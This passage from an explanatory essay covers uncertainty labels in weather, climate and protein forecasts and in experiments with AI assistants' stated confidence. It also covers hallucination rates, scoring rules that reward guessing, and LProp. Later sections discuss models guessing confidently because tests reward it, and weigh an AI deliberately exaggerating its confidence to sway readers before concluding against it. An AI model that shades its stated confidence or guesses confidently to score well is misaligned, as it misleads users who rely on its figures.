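The media can also remove a label completely. In late February 2001, computer forecasts suggested that a large storm might develop off the US East Coast. The National Research Council reports that television and private forecasters, under pressure from competitors, began predicting definite amounts of snow several days ahead. One in Philadelphia spoke of a possible 16 to 20 inches five days before the snow was due to start. The storm brought heavy snow to parts of New England but largely missed the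 big cities from New York to Washington. Some of the private and television forecasters there then criticised the National Weather Service for overestimating the storm.

### Climate models that warm too fast

Scientists can misuse labels as well. Researchers who study how climate change affects things like crops or rivers usually download results from dozens of climate models and average them. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that this had become unsafe because some of the newest models were "too hot".

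The IPCC's sixth report judged it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. The newest models ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC therefore based its temperature projections on the models combined with other evidence, including observed warming, instead of simply averaging the models. Researchers who took results directly from the model archive and weighted every model equally projected more warming than the IPCC did.

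An invented example shows how much including hot models can matter. Eight models project an average of 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and two hot ones project 4.2°C. The average of all ten is 3.0°C, or 11% more than without the hot models. If the damage to a crop rises with the square of the warming, the average damage is 28% higher. A reader of the resulting paper may take the large number of models as a sign of reliability.

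The failure arose partly because the uncertainty information was separate from the data, as with AlphaFold's PAE file. The IPCC published its assessed range in a report, while the researchers worked from data files that did not distinguish hot models from the others. But these researchers were expert users, and the IPCC had explained the problem publicly, so they had less excuse than the residents of Punta Gorda.

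Hausfather and colleagues proposed that researchers either leave out models whose warming falls outside the range that other evidence supports, or report effects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but it may still give a reasonable picture of a world that is 2°C warmer. So an auditor can't just count papers that average all the models, but would have to check whether each paper's conclusions depend on when the warming arrives.

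### Why disasters are a biased sample

Investigators study floods and hurricanes that went badly, so their cases can overstate how often labels are misread. Suppose 100 towns receive a river outlook like the one for Grand Forks. Eighty understand that it is a middle estimate and build their levees five feet above it, while 20 treat it as a maximum. If the river then rises four feet above the outlook everywhere, only those 20 flood. A team that interviews officials in the flooded towns will find that all of them misread the label, although only 20 of the 100 towns did.

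The weather service's review found that communities in the Red River basin had generally used its forecasts successfully. In most places, the river crested within one or two feet of the outlook. Far fewer people have written about Fargo's decision to sacrifice certain streets to save other parts of the city than about the attempt by Grand Forks and East Grand Forks to save everything.

Misreadings can also go unnoticed. In 6 of the 12 years with outlooks at East Grand Forks, the river stayed below the higher figure, so an official who mistook that figure for a maximum would have had no reason to doubt it in those years. Cases like Grand Forks and Charley therefore give good evidence of how labels fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers need records started before anyone knows the outcome, such as the German website's logs, and they would have to add what each manager decided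 and why.

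## Experiments on the confidence shown by AI assistants

Experiments record everyone's response to a label, while studies of disasters record only the responses of people who misread it. In a growing number of experiments, an AI shows its uncertainty by giving a percentage, highlighting its doubtful words or writing "I am not sure". Participants usually responded to these labels. They could also learn to correct a simple distortion in the labels if they were shown the truth after every answer. But the labels rarely made participants' final answers more accurate.

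### Learning how far to trust a percentage

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can work out for themselves that an AI overstates or understates its confidence. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants recruited online watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than guessing only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

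The AI was right half the time. Li and Steyvers drew its confidence from one bell curve when it was right and from another when it was wrong. The curves lie on a log-odds scale, where 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Their centres were always two units apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so they hardly overlapped. Moving both curves up made the AI overconfident, moving them down made it underconfident, and swapping them reversed the meaning of its confidence:

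| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Participants' accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard AI. The reversed AI was much harder to learn to use. Even in the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw it were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

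To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted this formula to each person's judgments:

log-odds(perceived chance that the AI is right) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the person's surprise at the result. At the start, the average participant treated a stated 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.6 to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. By the formula, these participants treated a stated 60% as about 70% at the start and 32% at the end, and a stated 80% as about 80% at the start and 88% at the end. With the reversed AI, successful learners ended with a negative w. The others ended with a w near zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence instead of continuing to trust it.

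The task was easier than it sounds because participants only had to find a cut-off in the AI's stated confidence, and most rounds gave them strong evidence of where it was. The two curves hardly overlap, so even the standard AI was poorly calibrated. With these settings, it was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60% confidence. The overconfident AI was almost always wrong at 60% and right about 95% of the time at 80%. Milder distortions take much longer to detect. If an AI is right on 70% of the answers it labels 80%, a user with perfect records would need more than 80 of those answers before the gap exceeded two standard errors.

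Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested distortions of about that size. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed, then let them change their answer after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants got no feedback, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the problem. The calibrated AI raised participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for each of the others.

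In a second experiment, another 126 people practised with feedback and read a statement on how the AI was miscalibrated. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in its suggestions, which were as good as before, and their results didn't significantly improve. Players of the road-salting game who began with the less accurate forecasts may have reacted similarly.

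### A miscalibrated AI that improved people's calibration

Seeing an AI's probabilities might also teach people to judge their own certainty better. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who learned to recognise blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and saw the correct answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's answer instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells without AI or feedback, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

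The AI was about 94% accurate, and the researchers told everyone so. They divided the novices into three equal groups:

- One group saw only the AI's verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".
- Another saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because its makers had trained it to predict the average of many human judgments.
- The third saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the AI's real accuracy. For more than 80% of cells, these were at most 10% or at least 90%.

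Only the group that saw the original, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Their mean squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which is a root-mean-square error falling from about 25 percentage points to 20.

The novices were right about 70% of the time at first, but almost half their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. When those in the original-probabilities group said 90%, the cell was a blast only about two thirds of the time. An AI that is right on 94% of cells has to give extreme probabilities to be calibrated, so its probabilities were a poor guide to how confident the much less accurate novices should be. The cautious AI's milder probabilities happened to suit them better. After seeing these, the novices gave fewer extreme answers, and when they said 90%, the cell was a blast about 77% of the time.

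Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, but a further analysis found no sign that people had learned from either set of probabilities to be more cautious about the harder cells. The novices had become less certain about easy and hard cells alike. This fits *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment with 40 joint tasks in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. In that experiment, the shift worsened calibration for the majority, who were overconfident to begin with.

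The benefit of the cautious AI therefore depends on the person watching it, since someone who was already too cautious would probably become worse calibrated. The study also covered only one task, one AI and a single session of about an hour, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or whether trained pathologists would show it. It measured judgments people made without the AI. Someone deciding how far to trust the AI's answer about a particular cell would instead be better off with the recalibrated probabilities, whose calibration error was 0.005, compared with 0.036 for the original ones.

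### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much detail about these differences to show. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all graduates and none in medical jobs, eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow the AI's links or search the web. They were in four equal groups. The first saw no uncertainty labels, and the second saw one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the AI's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red.

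People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without labels, and the effect didn't clearly depend on whether the AI was right. A few red words may have made the rest of the answer look reliable. The shading was also a doubtful guide to errors, since it showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, and a word can score low because a synonym would have done as well.

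The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. Participants who saw the diagram clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without labels, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper gives different click rates in another analysis, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a risk, because people may treat the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. But the diagram may also have helped people decide what to check, since those who saw it checked about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, a difference that was not clear in the group without labels.

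No display made the final answers more accurate. All four groups were right on 62 to 66% of questions, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The questions were so hard that checking often didn't establish the right answer. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half the questions wrong.

The three displays also differed in how they calculated and drew the uncertainty, not just in how much detail they gave. The researchers deliberately left the labels uncalibrated, as those of real chatbots often are. They compared about ten outcomes, so the modest rise in agreement with shaded words needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

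### Whether a percentage helps people override the AI

An ideal user accepts an AI's right answers and overrides its wrong ones. Researchers call this calibrated reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of information help users do this. In one study, 100 people tried to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. They got 25% right alone and between 54 and 60% with an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. The group that saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but not significantly better than the group that saw only its answer.

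People failed to use some of the information in those probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated after the experiment that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice had a much higher probability than its second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. The 69.5% figure may be too high if they tuned the cut-off to the same data.

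A second study gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on 60%:

| What participants saw | Their accuracy | Share of the AI's errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| with a probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| with an AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

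Readers can look for flaws in an explanation, which they can't do with a percentage. On the visual puzzles, though, people who saw written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group, although the differences there weren't statistically clear. Each group in both studies had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also chose the questions so that the AI would get four in ten wrong. If it normally does better on such questions, its probabilities were too high for this set, which would have disadvantaged the group that relied on them.

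In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdict on a factual claim, its stated certainty and two documents it had used. Participants could either use the verdict or ask for more research. They used it 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below, but said that the certainty had played a part in only 31% of their decisions, and the documents in 68%.

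The documents deserved more weight than the AI's stated certainty, because Warren and colleagues had made the AI right equally often at both levels of certainty. Participants weren't told this, so it was reasonable for them to respond to the percentage, but doing so didn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They still used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones. The percentage was also ambiguous. One verdict read "False" with 31% certainty, and since every claim was either true or false, a reader could have concluded that this one was 69% likely to be true.

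*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AIs answering questions together and similarly found that the AI's confidence weakly predicted whether people switched their answers. How much the confidence mattered depended on the quality of the AI's explanation.

### What readers infer from an AI's prose

Chatbots usually don't give their confidence as a percentage, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence readers miss as a result. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and these track its accuracy fairly well. The researchers compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 Americans, who read the models' answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

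The table gives two measures for each. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Ranking is the chance that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, so random estimates would score 50%.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Ranking: model | Ranking: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 26 | 75% | 59% |
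| PaLM2 | 15 | 29 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 17 | 78% | 59% |

Readers learned little from the models' ordinary explanations about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

Across the three models, readers had more confidence in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A wordy assistant will therefore seem more reliable than a terse one that is right equally often. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

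Plain statements of doubt helped. Readers gave the lowest estimates to explanations that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' ranking rose to 65–69%, and their calibration error for GPT-3.5 fell to 15 points. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this match by keeping only responses whose wording happened to fit, using the cut-offs that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 was 20 points, still an improvement on 26. All three models are old, so the gap for current ones may be quite different.

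The better wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is even less useful, because it applies equally to every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people. Information about the risks of chatbots lowered participants' trust in them as a source of health information, but participants felt no surer about when to rely on one.

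### Chatbot readers and weather users

Most Americans allow for some error in a weather forecast even when the forecast doesn't mention any. Readers of unlabelled chatbot answers were much worse at this. Practice is one likely reason, since people find out the next day whether a weather forecast was right, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never find out. The coloured-dot results support this explanation, because people corrected large distortions within 50 rounds when they got immediate feedback.

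Probabilities also improved decisions more in the road-salting game than in most of these experiments. A player who knows the costs and the chance of freezing has all the information needed to decide. Someone answering a medical or legal question has to find the right answer, and learns from a low probability only that the AI's answer may be wrong. The label is more useful to people who can respond to doubt by doing something else, such as ordering a test.

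A biologist who sees a low pLDDT can often run an experiment, which the participants in these studies couldn't do. But most of the studies used an AI that was right only 50 to 70% of the time, so participants saw errors frequently. AlphaFold's highest-scoring residues are usually close to their true positions, so a biologist who relies on them will see few errors to learn from, and each may take months to discover.

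None of these experiments tested experts in their own field. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists given an AI's probabilities were experts and they also became no more accurate on average. Feedback may matter more than expertise. If so, crystallographers should learn how reliable a prediction's scores are faster than biologists who use predictions only to choose mutations, because crystallographers soon find out whether a prediction works as a starting model.

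## What this implies for how AI systems should state uncertainty

Experiments with AI systems settle only a few of the choices designers must make about how an AI assistant states uncertainty. For the rest, designers have to reason by analogy from weather forecasts, medical scores and protein structures, whose users face different consequences and have different chances to learn from mistakes.

### Numbers, words or both

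In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express doubt in ordinary language and to give percentages only when a user wants them. Ordinary phrases suit a conversation, and readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". A percentage can also look like a measurement when the model has only produced a plausible number.

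People disagree about what probability words mean. Many readers gave the IPCC's "very likely" a much lower probability than the IPCC intended, and printing numbers beside the words helped. The meanings also shift with the subject, which is probably a bigger problem for an assistant that answers questions on every subject.

A number helps only if readers know what it refers to. When Warren and colleagues' AI marked a claim "False" with 31% certainty, it was unclear what the 31% referred to. "There is about a 70% chance that these two drugs interact" is clearer than "Confidence: 70%".

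Stated confidence also has to track whether the system is right, and for AI agents it often doesn't. In two simulated customer-service jobs, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, found that an agent's stated confidence separated failed runs from successful ones about as well as a coin toss. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

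A developer who hasn't checked a model's percentages against results should express uncertainty in words alone, because words imply less precision. After checking, the developer should probably use a phrase and a number together. The evidence for combining them comes from climate and weather statements, but the analogy is fairly close because the reader's task is the same.

### One score or several

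AlphaFold needs two scores because pLDDT doesn't cover the arrangement of domains. Similarly, an assistant that recommends a drug dose may be unsure whether it has read the patient's weight correctly, or whether the guideline applies to children. A doctor who sees only "70% confident" can't tell which of these to check.

Users have to learn what each extra score means, and they can confuse it with the others. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram, which gave a separate percentage for each argument, led people to check the AI's answers less and didn't make their own answers more accurate.

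Agents need to estimate at least the reliability of each step and the reliability of the whole task, because the first doesn't determine the second. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the task fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. It succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same runs, and only 50% if no run contains more than one. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are related, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer.

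The developer should therefore estimate the success rate of whole tasks directly from records of past runs. A sensible display would show that figure first and add another only if the user could act on it, for example by checking the weakest step. The need for a whole-task estimate follows from the arithmetic, but the advice about the display rests mostly on an analogy with proteins, and the one relevant experiment with an AI found no gain in accuracy from more detail.

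### Answering with a label or declining to answer

Withholding the doubtful part of an answer protects people who never read labels. Crystallography software does this when it deletes residues with a pLDDT below 70, and the trimmed models usually work. Withholding would be useful for an assistant too, because people who know an answer is doubtful often can't find a better one, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

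The right confidence cut-off for showing a prediction depends on the user. A historian looking for a lead may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a pharmacist may not want one with a 90% chance. A fixed cut-off also removes some good predictions and can bias the results of anyone who collects the answers as data.

The AlphaFold database shows only the better-scoring complexes on its website, and EMBL planned to release millions of lower-scoring ones for bulk download. An assistant could make a similar compromise by leaving a doubtful claim out of its main answer, saying that it has done so, and offering the claim on request. Without that notice, the user couldn't tell whether the assistant had omitted a doubtful claim or never considered it. This recommendation is based on how biologists handle files, not on tests with chatbot users.

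### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and records whether they answer wrongly or admit that they don't know. On its page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. These are some recent results:

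| Model | Effort setting | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October 2026 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | November 2026 | 55% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort, so a model's tendency to guess can depend on its settings.

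A model's hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79% of questions right. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, which is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. But of the questions it answers fully, it gets only about 13% wrong.

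Different testers also use the same name for different measures. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The model's hallucination rate was 51% on Artificial Analysis' measure.

A model could get a perfect rate by declining every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon didn't get its low rate this way, since at high effort it led the whole test in October, with wrong answers counted against it. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose slightly, so a developer can cut guessing without losing correct answers. The later rise to 59% is harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

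### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for tests that reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests and found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring.

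They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The model's choice is then like the fruit grower's, except that the threshold is given in the question.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and would have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 300:

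| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Score if it guesses all 300 | Score if it declines all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 760 | 700 |
| 1 point | 50% | 520 | 700 |
| 3 points | 75% | 40 | 700 |

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Tests that only count right answers score the last three the same, so a model trained to do well on them gets no reward for following the ranking among those three.

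The argument shows what the incentive is, but not how much of the guessing it explains. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' overall index while guessing much less than its rivals. One of the index's nine tests penalises wrong answers. Changing the tests may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on human ratings, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

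A test that penalizes wrong answers may still not measure how well a model labels its uncertainty. Artificial Analysis takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a model should expect to gain by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A well-calibrated model that maximized its score would therefore answer when it was 60% sure, and would get four in ten of those answers wrong. The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer with a clear warning and one without.

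### A probability or a recommendation

An assistant that knows a user's costs can do the cost-loss calculation for them. It could say that a patient's risk is above the 10% level at which treatment becomes worthwhile, instead of reporting a 12% risk. This would help people who set their threshold too high, as players of the road-salting game did. It would also help Germany's grid operators, who make too many decisions to convert probabilities by hand.

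But people may not follow advice if they can't see the reasons for it. Players of the salting game soon stopped following the computer's recommendations, and advice helped them much more when it included the probability.

The assistant may also get the costs wrong, and some users, like the German road planners, won't supply them. If an assistant assumes a threshold of 10% for a user whose actual threshold is 30%, its advice will be wrong whenever the risk falls between the two. A user who sees the probability and the assumed threshold can at least notice the mistake.

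Giving the probability, the threshold and the recommendation together has better experimental support than the other choices, although the experiments involved weather and small prizes. People may be more willing to follow an assistant's advice if they can ask it questions about that advice, but explaining the advice didn't improve average results in the salting game.

When an organisation makes the same decision thousands of times, it may do better to let a program apply the threshold. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues similarly propose sending most chest X-rays to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. But their proposal rests on a calculation from experimental data, so a hospital would need to test it on its own patients before relying on it.

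### Whether to shade the figure

Those radiologists responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, so a designer might want the AI to exaggerate. In the earlier example, a radiologist starts at 20% and moves to only about 30% on seeing the AI's prediction, when independent evidence would justify 50%. If 10% of patients have an abnormality, the AI's true estimate is 31%, but it would have to report 92% to get the radiologist to 50%.

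The argument for exaggeration is that a label exists to give people accurate beliefs. If the designer knows that the true figure will leave the radiologist's estimate at 30%, reporting it is honest only in a narrow sense. There is also some evidence that exaggeration can work. In 2022 Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported online experiments in which people gave better final answers when a well-calibrated AI appeared more confident than it was.

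The obvious objection is that 92% is false. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to convey more or less confidence than they have. A defender of shading could reply that the confidence readers end up with is what counts. That is a fair argument about words like "very likely", which have no meaning apart from how people use them, but a percentage has a fixed meaning that anyone can check against outcomes. If an AI said 92% about things that happened 31% of the time, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was shading deliberately or was badly calibrated. The developer couldn't announce the policy either, because readers who knew about it would discount the figures.

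An exaggerated figure also has to suit everyone who sees it. A radiologist who weighed the evidence correctly would raise their estimate from 20% to 96% on seeing it. A program that compares the figure with a treatment threshold would use it without adjustment. The AI could adjust its exaggeration to each reader, but then two colleagues would get different figures for the same X-ray, and either figure could mislead the next person to receive it.

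Readers who get feedback learn to correct for the exaggeration, as Li and Steyvers' participants did within 50 rounds. The developer would then have to exaggerate more, and readers would have to learn again. People with that much feedback can also learn to use an honest figure, so they don't need the exaggeration.

Where people get no feedback, shading could keep working, but any mistake in its size or direction would also keep affecting their decisions. In Li, Yang and colleagues' study, an overconfident AI improved the accuracy of participants who got no feedback less than a calibrated one did. This seems to conflict with the 2022 result and suggests that exaggeration helps only if it fits the task and the reader. In the blood cell study, an overly cautious AI improved novices' calibration, but their judgment was tested after they stopped using the AI, so the study doesn't support shading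 the figures people use to decide.

On balance, the AI should report its actual estimate, and the designer should change the display around it. The display could add that 31% is about three times the usual rate, or ask for the radiologist's own estimate and combine the two. That calculation would have to account for both estimates coming from the same image. The case for reporting the actual estimate rests mostly on argument, since the experiments conflict and none followed people long enough to see trust change.

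### Labels that travel with the value

A sentence such as "I'm fairly sure" may be enough for a person, but a program needs a field it can read. The audit of ToolUniverse found programs that dropped such fields before they reached an agent. The field should therefore be required in the output, and it should state the event the uncertainty refers to, the scale, and the kind of cases on which the developer checked calibration. AlphaFold's use of the B-factor column for confidence scores shows the danger of a number without a clear name. People still need a visible label, because few will open a separate file.

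This advice comes from recorded software failures, not from trials of better formats. It also leaves open how much information about uncertainty an agent should pass on. A probability can prevent confidence laundering, in which one agent's uncertain choice looks certain to the next, but it doesn't include the reasons for doubt. An agent that receives "yes, 60%" and then finds new evidence has little basis for deciding how much to revise that probability.

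Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, describe a way to pass on more. It works like this:

1. The first agent reads its evidence and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
2. For each answer, LProp also saves a short list of numbers, usually 64, that summarises the language model's internal activity when it considers that answer.
3. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network compares it with the saved numbers and raises or lowers each answer's probability. In some tasks it revises the saved numbers too.
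4. The second agent chooses the answer with the highest probability. Its stated uncertainty is one minus that probability.

In one example, which Shi and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, a statistics question had four options. The first agent gave 92% to option D and 5% to the correct option, B. B rose to 77% after the second agent received a worked solution, and to 87% after a check of that solution. The stated uncertainty rose from 8% to 23% and then fell to 13%, as it should when an agent drops a confident mistake and then finds support for the new answer.

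They compared LProp with simpler handoffs on four sets of questions, using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Question set | Questions | Before new evidence | Probabilities passed on | Text summary passed on | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no questions about a passage | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
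| mathematics | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| questions that draw on several documents | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

LProp did best on all four kinds of question, but a text summary of about a hundred words of the first agent's evidence achieved most of the gain. The difference of 15 answers in the first row could be due to chance. LProp's advantage was clearer in identifying its own errors. Shi and colleagues tested it on the same four kinds of question with two small models, against four published methods. In all eight comparisons, it was 8 to 28 percentage points better than the best of these methods at giving wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones. It also processed less text than any of them.

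LProp needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell their models through an API usually don't provide. Developers would also have to retrain it for each model, and nobody has tested it on a large one. On the questions about several documents, it can't find the correct answer if the first agent didn't include it among its candidates. An agent can pass on a written summary without access to the model's internals, and a person can read it too.
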